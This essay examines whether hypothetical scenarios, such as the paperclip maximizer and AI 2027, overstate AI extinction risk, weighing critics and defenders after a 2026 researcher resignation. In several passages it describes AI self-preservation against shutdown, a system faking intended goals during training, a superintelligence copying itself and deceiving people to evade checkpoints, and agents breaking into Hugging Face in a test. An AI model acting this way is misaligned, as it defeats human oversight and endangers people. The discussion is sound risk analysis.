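# Do Hypothetical Scenarios Overstate the Danger of AI?

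## What the dispute is about

Many warnings about artificial intelligence rest on hypothetical scenarios, which describe events that have not happened. Some are parables, such as the one about a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips. Others are stories, with dates, in which AI systems take power within a few years. Critics argue that reasoning from them makes the danger look larger than the evidence allows. Defenders reply that nobody can prepare for an unprecedented event without describing it first. Some people who worry about AI think the stories are unnecessary because measured growth in AI capabilities already justifies concern. Researchers had argued about this for years before a resignation in September 2026 brought the question to a mass audience.

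On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years working on pretraining (the stage in which a language model learns from very large amounts of text), first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that those developing AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the post had more than 125 million views and that he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that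 Coxon called the safety work at the two companies inadequate to the pressure around it, but never fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". In the same post, which CBS News quoted in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

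Both men were talking about future AI systems rather than the models now in use. Hubinger called the risk from current models low, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human input. Ten months earlier, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Because the disputed claim is about systems that do not exist, inspecting existing models could not settle it on its own.

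Many of the replies dismissed the warnings as speculation. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe, but told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. The newsletter Big Technology called the percentages "guesswork" made to look like mathematics. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* questioned where the estimates came from but did not dismiss the warning. But Geoffrey Hinton, an outsider who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to the magazine Prospect. Coxon himself conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as quoted by two Associated Press reporters in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

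### The terms

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an earlier stage, when a system roughly matches people across the full range of intellectual work, though journalists and companies often don't distinguish clearly between the two terms.

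An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. This requires neither malice nor great intelligence. Brookings gives the example of a computer racing game in which developers trained an agent to collect points, assuming this would teach it to win. The agent learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

Existential risk means human extinction or any permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, whereas Hubinger's figure concerned only extinction. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, complains that people in AI safety use "existential risk" to mean very different things, but credits Hubinger with at least being clear.

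Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and projecting it forward. Applied to AI, it produces a forecast of capability, but predicting harm from that capability requires a further argument.

### The paperclip maximizer and *AI 2027*

The standard thought experiment (a simplified, imagined case used to work out what follows from a set of assumptions) is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. A superintelligent system is given the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. When Bostrom described the case in 2003, he used it to warn that people might ask a superintelligence for something that looks desirable and get "a false utopia", in which the things that matter most to human life are gone for good.

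Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the paperclip example famous. Brookings, following a summary by Joshua Gans, describes how the machine would come into conflict with people. In this version, the machine draws resources away from every other activity, and people try to stop it. Because it can't make paperclips if it is switched off, it develops an interest in its own survival that nobody gave it. Humans then become a threat to its goal as well as competitors for material. The machine is much smarter than they are, so it probably wins.

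The choice of paperclips is deliberately arbitrary, because a harmless product shows that the disaster needs no hatred of humans. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument without paperclips. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he asks the reader to imagine escaped AI systems with no concern for people and any goal that more computers would serve. By default, he thinks, they would remake the world into one where humans cannot live. Both versions assume enormous capability, a goal that leaves out human welfare, and no effective check. The ending follows fairly naturally from those assumptions, but neither version addresses whether anyone will build such a system, or whether engineers would catch the fault in a weaker one first.

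The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on OpenAI's governance team and left because he thought the company reckless. His co-author Eli Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and it narrates how this happens through recursive self-improvement. By the end of 2025, in the story, AI agents have become especially good at helping with AI research. They speed up the development of their successors, which soon far surpass human researchers. In one of the story's endings, AI systems take over in 2030.

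The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column from the week *AI 2027* was released, used both "fiction" and "forecast" to describe it. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the events were his best attempt at guessing what would actually happen, and that Scott Alexander, a co-author, then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Lifland was more guarded. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained, and he described a tradeoff between plausibility and detail. Unlike the paperclip case, *AI 2027* gives dates, so readers can compare it with events as they happen.

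### Three uses of a scenario

People put scenarios to at least three uses, and each calls for its own kind of support.

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible if known facts do not rule out any of its steps. A critic can rebut it by finding one step that they do rule out. For example, CityNews reports that researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, examined whether AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons. They concluded that "at present" it could not, because strict safeguards in command and control systems block a necessary step. They added that this could change if states brought AI models into the decision chain or if the models gained unauthorized access. The finding does not include a probability for either circumstance, and a claim about what is possible does not need one.

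A prediction needs much more support, because its author has to give reasons to expect these events rather than the many others one could equally well imagine, and every added detail is one more thing that can fail to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based theirs on trend extrapolations, wargames, comments from experts, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. The chief success is a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, which the group regards as wrong on many points but right about several developments, including export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. How much all this supports the prediction is open to doubt, but it is the right type of evidence. A scenario's vividness and the absence of a refutation are not evidence that it will happen.

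Planners also use scenarios to test whether their plans would cope. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* starts from two questions: whether automated research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control the most advanced systems. It develops five scenarios from these questions, each with two possible endings, and draws policy lessons from the whole set. The ten endings cannot all come true, but the exercise only needs situations varied enough to expose a weak plan and an honest account of what would follow in each. A city can likewise rehearse for a flood that it considers unlikely this year. But rehearsal takes money and attention, so a scenario with a negligible chance of occurring isn't worth rehearsing.

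These uses are easily confused in practice. After *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wrote a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Yet a CNN report carried by Scripps News describes both works as "projecting what the future of AI development might look like". A reader of that sentence would take a proposal for a forecast. People make the same kind of mistake when they take the paperclip maximizer, which demonstrates what could follow from a badly chosen goal, as a claim about what is coming.

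### What it means to overstate the danger

Overstating the danger here means giving it a higher probability than the evidence supports. Severity is a separate matter, since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be as bad as an outcome can be. A person who says only that AI could kill everyone has not overstated the danger, as long as that is possible. A person who puts the probability at 10% when the evidence supports 1% has overstated it tenfold. If the evidence supports no figure, which is Big Technology's view, then giving one is false precision, and the true danger might be smaller or larger than the number given.

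Waiting may not settle the dispute either. Someone who gives a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years thinks humanity will probably survive the decade. Survival would therefore be only weak evidence against the estimate, so we have to judge it mainly by the reasons behind it.

Those reasons can be bad while the conclusion is true. If a man believes his house will catch fire because he dreamed it, his argument is worthless, but the house may still have faulty wiring. Marcus is unconvinced by the account in Soares's book of how AI would wipe out humanity. If he is right, that account should persuade nobody, and the probability of extinction depends on the remaining evidence, which may support a low estimate or a substantial one.

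Soares considers the details irrelevant because a superintelligence would find methods that no human has thought of. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on any particular scenario, but this also makes it harder to disprove. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the Scripps News report that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Without particular scenarios, the case has to rest on either the general argument about goals and capability or the measured record.

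### The positions

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, represents the view that scenarios mislead. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence are "handwaving", which is acceptable in conversation or debate. He wants law and regulation to rest on a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

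Kokotajlo thinks scenarios are needed. He sees value in trying to predict what will actually happen, which most fiction does not attempt. His group defends the length of its stories by arguing that working through events step by step reveals what high-level abstractions obscure.

People who hold that trends alone are reason enough to worry usually cite a June 2024 essay by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In Brookings's summary, the essay argues that capability rises with the amount of training data, the size of the model and the computing power spent on training. Algorithms also grow more efficient, and techniques such as step-by-step reasoning draw out more of what a model can do. The argument concludes that AI systems will become very capable, and anyone who already thinks such systems would be hard to control can worry without a story about how the world ends.

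Many people hold a mixture of these views. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he wants a serious debate about AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Big Technology called the extinction percentages science fiction, but added that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. *AI 2027* is a scenario built partly from extrapolated trends. Coxon also argued mostly from the trend in his resignation thread, telling readers that they had all witnessed the progress and that it was "not slowing". When someone in effect asked him for the scenario later that month, he said he needed to work on communicating it.

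## The case that scenario arguments overstate the danger

Some critics of these arguments object to the probabilities that people assign to an AI catastrophe. Others object to the assumptions in the scenarios, to the way people reason from them, or to the motives of those who present them. Answering one of these objections often doesn't answer the others.

### Where a probability could come from

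Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. They point out that if somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting on it. Listeners can ignore the odds someone offers on a horse race, so those odds need no explanation, but a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom because of a probability, especially if the limits burden some people more than others. Their example is a restriction on openly releasing AI models.

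In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, deducing the answer from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers form the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Choosing the class always takes some judgment. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan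 and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know.

A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can model how the frequency of impacts changes with energy and extend that relationship to larger sizes. A separate calculation, based on data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics, estimates how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long period and make agriculture collapse worldwide. Combining the two gives a probability of catastrophe.

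Neither part of that calculation exists for AI. Incidents have occurred, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody knows how the frequency of small failures relates to the frequency of enormous ones, or where the threshold for losing control lies. The unknowns concern technology and government rather than a physical system. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain and making assumptions about how much computation a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far less reliable than the asteroid model. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

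A reader who commented on their essay pointed out another difference between asteroids and AI. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, so it makes sense to ask how large the risk is if nobody intervenes. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a usable product, so it is unclear what "the risk without any precautions" would mean for AI.

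The remaining basis for estimating the danger is judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) spent months trying to persuade one another about existential risks. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI system might cool the Earth because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. They also argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, since nobody would believe a forecast of an alien landing because the forecaster was good at predicting elections.

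Another reader replied in a comment under the essay that an uncertain risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and they promise to argue for this elsewhere. But that claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it has to meet the standard they set for other people's forecasts.

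The alien example is also less helpful than it looks. People dismiss an 80% chance of a landing partly because they already think a landing very unlikely, and they have some reason to, since none has happened in recorded history. That record is little help in judging superintelligent AI, because no such AI has ever existed. If there are no past cases, theory or proven forecasters to rely on, an estimate of one in a million lacks support just as an estimate of 10% does.

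Narayanan and Kapoor answer this by putting the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others, which is why they set aside the question of whether forecasters might be underestimating the danger. This is a defensible principle for making laws, though not everyone will share it. Regulators already require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. But a rule about who must justify a policy has no bearing on how large the danger is. Their argument is strong against anyone who presents 10% as a measured quantity, but it gives no reason to believe 0.1% instead, and they say that better evidence could in principle change their minds.

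### What a takeover story has to assume

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, examines the reasoning rather than the numbers in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a post published before the release of ChatGPT. She reduces the argument for existential risk to three claims. The first is that any superhuman AI systems people build will probably be goal-directed. The second is that their goals will probably be so bad that the resulting future would be worth about as much to humans as an empty universe. The third is that systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from humans. She then lists the gaps she sees in each claim.

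Grace's main complaint about goal-directedness is that the term covers very different things. In theory, a system could be a utility maximizer, which always does whatever best serves a fixed measure of success. The paperclip machine is one example. Such a system has reason to seek control over almost everything, because almost everything could be useful to it. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but they will still fight over energy if it is short.

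Most useful machines are not maximizers. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature by modest means. A maximizer with the same aim would upgrade the house, buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks a great many systems could fall between the two, doing what their owners want without searching for new and strange ways to do it. She suggests that a household robot built from a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules would tidy the house reliably and have no tendency to become more single-minded. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company by unexpected means, and buyers of AI may feel the same, especially if maximizers are as dangerous as they are in the scenarios.

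A reader of her post objected that competition will lead people to prefer a system told to make as much money as possible over one told to behave like a human investor, because the first will earn more. Grace also described a possible economy in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output, like the image generator DALL-E, and companies could easily avoid building agents. Companies now build agents on purpose. An agent that works through a long task is still far from being a utility maximizer, though, so this gap has narrowed since 2022 but has not closed.

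On the second claim, Grace asks how far an AI system's values could differ from ours before the result became catastrophic. People disagree with one another about what matters, but few would call a future shaped by somebody else's values as bad as extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, has argued that value is fragile. He thinks an AI system whose goals included everything people care about except avoiding boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated over and over. Grace answers that a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Systems that learn from many examples rarely make that sort of mistake; image generators, for example, produce faces with noses.

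The comparison with faces is limited because anyone can see whether a face looks right. Values are not visible, as a reader of Grace's post pointed out, and a system that infers them from behavior will also learn from people's errors and lapses. Grace herself raises a worse possibility, that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and its good behavior in training would not reveal them. She also suggests that taking over the world only makes sense for a system that cares about the distant future. Someone who wants to win a timed chess game, for example, should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

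The third claim is about power. Grace thinks people misunderstand why humans dominate the planet. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, whereas an average person in modern America can order drinks from overseas. The difference comes from accumulated and shared knowledge and from large-scale cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat smarter than one person should therefore not be expected to outdo a whole society.

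Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and that a large number of them might together outperform a large number of people. She objects that the basic argument treats several empirical questions as settled: how much thinking AI systems would do in total, how much of it would go into seizing power, and how quickly AI could improve AI.

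Grace's last objection is that the same three steps would also show that corporations will destroy humanity. Corporations pursue goals that nobody has fully aligned with human welfare, they seek power, and they can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. Yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. One reasonable reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order or go to the police, and that an AI system might not need such people. But this reply adds a premise that the original argument left out, and it makes the danger depend on how far machines have replaced human workers.

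Grace still calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. The gaps she identifies therefore weaken Soares's position much more than Hubinger's. A long list of doubtful premises can lower a probability a good deal without making it negligible. Someone who gives the first claim an even chance, and each later claim an even chance if the ones before it are true, still ends up with a one in eight chance of a terrible future once people build superhuman AI.

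Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, questions the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. His 2025 article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *Artificial General Intelligence*, is subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". According to Georgia Tech, his university, Mueller set out to discover whether the existential threat was a real possibility and found that nobody could agree on what AGI meant. He also concluded that society shapes how far AI can go, and that the role of policymakers depends on the particular application. He says computer scientists are so absorbed in the mechanisms, and so overwhelmed by their success, that they are not very good at placing AI in its social and historical context.

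Mueller's point about definitions is a fair warning against treating AGI as a single event with a date. It is a weaker objection to takeover scenarios, which depend on particular abilities such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Each of these can be assessed without agreeing on what general intelligence is. His point about society is more important, because anyone who describes machines steadily gaining power usually has to explain why people keep giving it to them. That point is reassuring only if people use the control they have, which competing companies may find difficult.

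### When "if" becomes "then"

The complaint that speculation turns into prediction is older than the current argument about AI. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, made it about nanotechnology. In the 2000s, some writers expected that field to lead to brain implants, enhanced minds and even immortality, and ethicists had begun to debate the consequences. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected that a typical statement in this debate began with a possible technology and ended with a consequence that demanded attention now. The second half of the statement treated as inevitable what the first half had presented as merely possible.

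Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality is already complicit in murder. The speaker drops the condition without giving evidence that it will be met, and so turns a hypothetical question into a moral demand. Nordmann's other examples include the suggestion that if machines come to act more and more on their own, lawmakers must change the criminal code to hold the machines responsible.

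He had three objections to this habit. First, foresight that seems tough-minded but depends on credulity does not deserve to be taken seriously. Second, ethical concern is scarce, and people waste it on implausible futures. Third, he thought some of the questions about transformed human beings were unintelligible. He also complained that writers assume engineers could build whatever the laws of nature allow.

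Anyone who treats the paperclip case as a prediction drops the "if" in the same way. The criticism applies less to *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues at least offer reasons to think the condition will come true. Nordmann would probably have disliked those reasons, because he scorned people who extended the growth curve of computer chips to technology in general.

He did not object to every conditional about the future. When people say that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue, they are led to ask whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them, which are questions about present conditions. Readers can assess a warning about AI in the same way, by asking what would have to be true for the "if" to happen and how much of that is already true.

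Nordmann's opponents can accept all this and still defend speculation. If ethicists waited until a technology was available, scientists would have no guidance while deciding what to build. An improbable scenario can also be worth thinking about, because under ordinary cost-benefit analysis people should prepare for an unlikely outcome if it is bad enough, which is why they insure their houses against fire. The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a position in between. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies, provided that those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on, but he would not call the result applied ethics.

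However, an appeal to high stakes can make the probability of harm irrelevant. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it more important than everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Defenders of scenarios can avoid this problem by treating the harm as enormous but finite, but then they need some reason to think its probability is not negligible.

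### Warning signs along the way

Much like Khlaaf, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects that claims of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable. That is a fair complaint about Soares's refusal to rely on any particular story, but the general claim of catastrophe depends on smaller claims that people can investigate. Grace ends most of her objections by describing how the world might look if she is right. In one of these worlds, people train AI systems to care about what particular humans care about, and as far as anyone can tell the systems usually do. In another, training has never produced an agent unexpectedly. Researchers can compare these descriptions with what they observe, although good results from weak systems may not carry over to much stronger ones. Some sceptical claims are just as hard to test in advance, such as the claim that people would notice a superintelligence turning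 against them.

In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers grant that extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility". But they consider it extremely unlikely because they think people could notice the danger and intervene at several points along the way, and they try to describe what the warning signs would be.

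One argument is based on how extinctions happen. A species wipes out another by competing for the same resources, hunting or consuming it, or changing the environment it needs. Intelligence is not the deciding factor. In the late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, including many that were no doubt more intelligent than plants.

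They argue that none of the three routes is currently open to AI. It does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and buildings. A superintelligence would presumably see that it needs humans as humans need oxygen-producing plants. Killing them would make sense only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. AI cannot hunt people unless someone gives it weapons, and governments can refuse to do that. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centers people build and how they power them. The remedy for machines that might manipulate people into doing their work is training and tools against manipulation, as with email fraud today.

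This is one of the most useful sceptical arguments, because we can learn from it what to watch. But dependence protects people only while it lasts. A system that needed humans for twenty years would have a reason to cooperate for that long, so its good behavior would be little evidence of what it would do afterwards. Dependence also would not restrain a system that did not care about its own survival. The Devonian example is also a problem for the argument, since it shows that one form of life can destroy most others without competing with them or intending anything.

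*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses the checkpoints argument in detail. It includes a blunter version from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was describing AI as an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it. The paper also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one".

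They doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and most other intellectual work. It could make money on financial markets, deceive people with convincing fakes and break into military networks, so it would not need anyone to give it weapons. It would expect people to try to switch it off and would copy itself elsewhere first. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do great damage.

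The weakness of this reply is that much of it follows from the definition. Grace asked whether greater intelligence brings that much power, and defining a system as superior and then listing what a superior system would do does not answer that question. Skill at hacking is not enough to get into a network with no outside connection or to build a chip factory. Still, Swoboda and colleagues need only one route to stay open, so relying on late checkpoints works only if every route is closed.

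They have a higher opinion of the checkpoint that comes before anyone builds a superintelligence, but say it depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that people would recognize they were about to build something dangerous. New abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning, and developers still understand little about how their models work inside. The second is that people would then agree to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization where Uuk works, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, and none did.

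The refusal is evidence about competition between companies, but it does not settle how they would behave later. In 2023 a company could decline because it saw no immediate danger in its next model. It might not decline after a serious accident or under government pressure. The checkpoints argument is strongest if AI develops slowly, fails visibly and leaves time to respond. The scenarios that frighten people most involve fast progress and hidden failures, so the two sides partly disagree about how quickly AI will develop.

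### Who gains from the warnings

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the people who produce risk estimates lean towards alarm. The belief that AI can change the world draws people into AI research, and their colleagues then reinforce it. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the AI safety community as rather insular. It seems to them that a high "p(doom)", slang for a person's own estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, has become a way of showing commitment. There is also overlap between forecasters and effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in extinction risks. A group that was biased about elections would soon discover it from the results, but forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way.

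This is a plausible account of how a whole community might overestimate a danger, but it doesn't show that the community has done so. Volcanologists presumably think about eruptions more than most people do, partly because of who chooses the subject and partly because of what they learn. One would have to look at the evidence itself to tell the two influences apart. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the pattern doesn't prove that any individual forecaster is biased.

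A more cynical theory is that AI companies like the warnings because they make the companies' products seem powerful, which could attract investors. The warnings might also give technology executives more influence over regulation and draw attention away from harms that their products already cause. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called the talk of existential threats a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that such talk encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation.

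Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the fear of extinction. Industries with dangerous products usually play the danger down, as tobacco and energy companies did. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company that wanted to advertise the danger of its technology would have no reason to do that. However, a company could talk freely about distant dangers while keeping quiet about those in its own work.

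Even a proven financial motive would not settle whether the danger is overstated. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits when its customers fear burglars, but its profits do not affect the number of burglaries. A motive does affect how much weight the firm's word deserves. If an executive gives a 10% estimate without explaining it, listeners have only the executive's word, and a financial interest is a good reason to discount it. If the executive sets out an argument, other people can check its premises. Coxon, for his part, gave up equity to leave.

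Sceptics also have interests. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google, which would presumably prefer governments not to treat its products as a threat to humanity. His affiliation does not weaken his arguments about supply chains and robots, just as Uuk's does not weaken the case against checkpoints.

Marcus is harder to place on either side. He accepts that people inside the companies are sincerely afraid, which fits badly with the idea that the warnings are a sales technique and better with the idea that a close-knit group has talked itself into a mistake. He also accepts many other risks from AI, and someone could agree with him completely about 2030 and still worry about extinction by 2060. Richards and colleagues similarly think that AI could be involved in the deaths of millions of people, for instance through a fault in an automated nuclear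 weapons system, and they consider a flawed and not very intelligent machine more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one.

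## The case for reasoning from hypothetical scenarios

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, defended thought experiments about AI in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts from January 2022. He was sceptical at first and, like most people in his field, trusted data more than imagined cases. He still gives more weight to evidence from existing systems, but he came to think this evidence is a reason to take some thought experiments seriously.

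### Engineering and Philosophy

Steinhardt describes two approaches to the dangers of future AI, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from faults in existing systems and worry about those that are already serious or likely to get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach ask what a very advanced system would do and accept assumptions that no current system satisfies, as in the paperclip case. Both groups regard misaligned objectives as a problem, but an engineer might cite Facebook's recommender system, whereas a philosopher would cite the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and is more likely to think that humanity's existence is at stake.

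Engineers usually predict the future by extending current trends. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), Steinhardt objects that larger systems often do things that smaller ones could not do at all. He calls this emergence, meaning a qualitative change that results from an increase in quantity. Emergence is also common outside AI. *More Is Different In Other Domains* gives the example of spiders, which put patterns in their webs that birds can see but insects cannot, because birds' eyes have more cells.

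His examples from AI include GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had trained it to do so. Another is "grokking", which researchers described in 2021 after training networks on small logic and arithmetic problems. After 1,000 steps, the networks answered every training problem correctly but almost no new ones. After about 100,000 steps, their score on new problems suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. Someone who had extended the trend from the first 50,000 steps would have predicted that the networks would keep failing on new problems.

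Steinhardt lists four such breaks in the history of AI, in about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that they are becoming more frequent. He admits that he may have picked examples that fit his conclusion and remembered recent ones more easily.

Other researchers doubt that the jumps are real. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes work by Schaeffer and his colleagues, who found that many apparent leaps came from scoring methods that were especially harsh on small models. When they used fairer measures, the leaps disappeared. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten digits of an answer are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 99%, its pass rate rises from about 11% to about 90%, so steady progress on individual digits can look like a sudden jump in the score.

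This weakens the claim that nobody could have predicted the changes. But forecasters have to pick the right measure before they know which ability will matter, and a model that usually gets the whole answer right can do work that its predecessor could not. Steinhardt's argument depends only on forecasters sometimes missing such changes.

### Three anchors

Steinhardt's *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) recommends that forecasters combine several "anchors", which are classes of things that resemble future AI systems in some respects. Current systems are the obvious anchor, but relying on them alone leads people to overlook abilities that have not yet appeared.

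Comparison with humans is a second way to ground hypothetical scenarios. People can do things that current systems do badly, and sufficiently advanced systems will presumably be able to do them too. But these comparisons are risky because they are very persuasive and have a mixed record at best. For example, people easily assume that a machine as clever as a person will also have a person's motives.

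Thought experiments are the third anchor. Steinhardt's main example is to imagine an AI system as a perfect optimizer and ask what it would do. The answers often contradict both current experience and human intuition, so he values them as an independent check. But imagining a perfect optimizer leaves out nearly everything researchers know about neural networks, including their tendency to generalize in natural ways. Early thought experiments also featured one AI system far more powerful than any other technology, whereas Steinhardt expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. He thinks thought experiments reveal large problems well but handle details badly, which makes them less useful to engineers looking for a solution.

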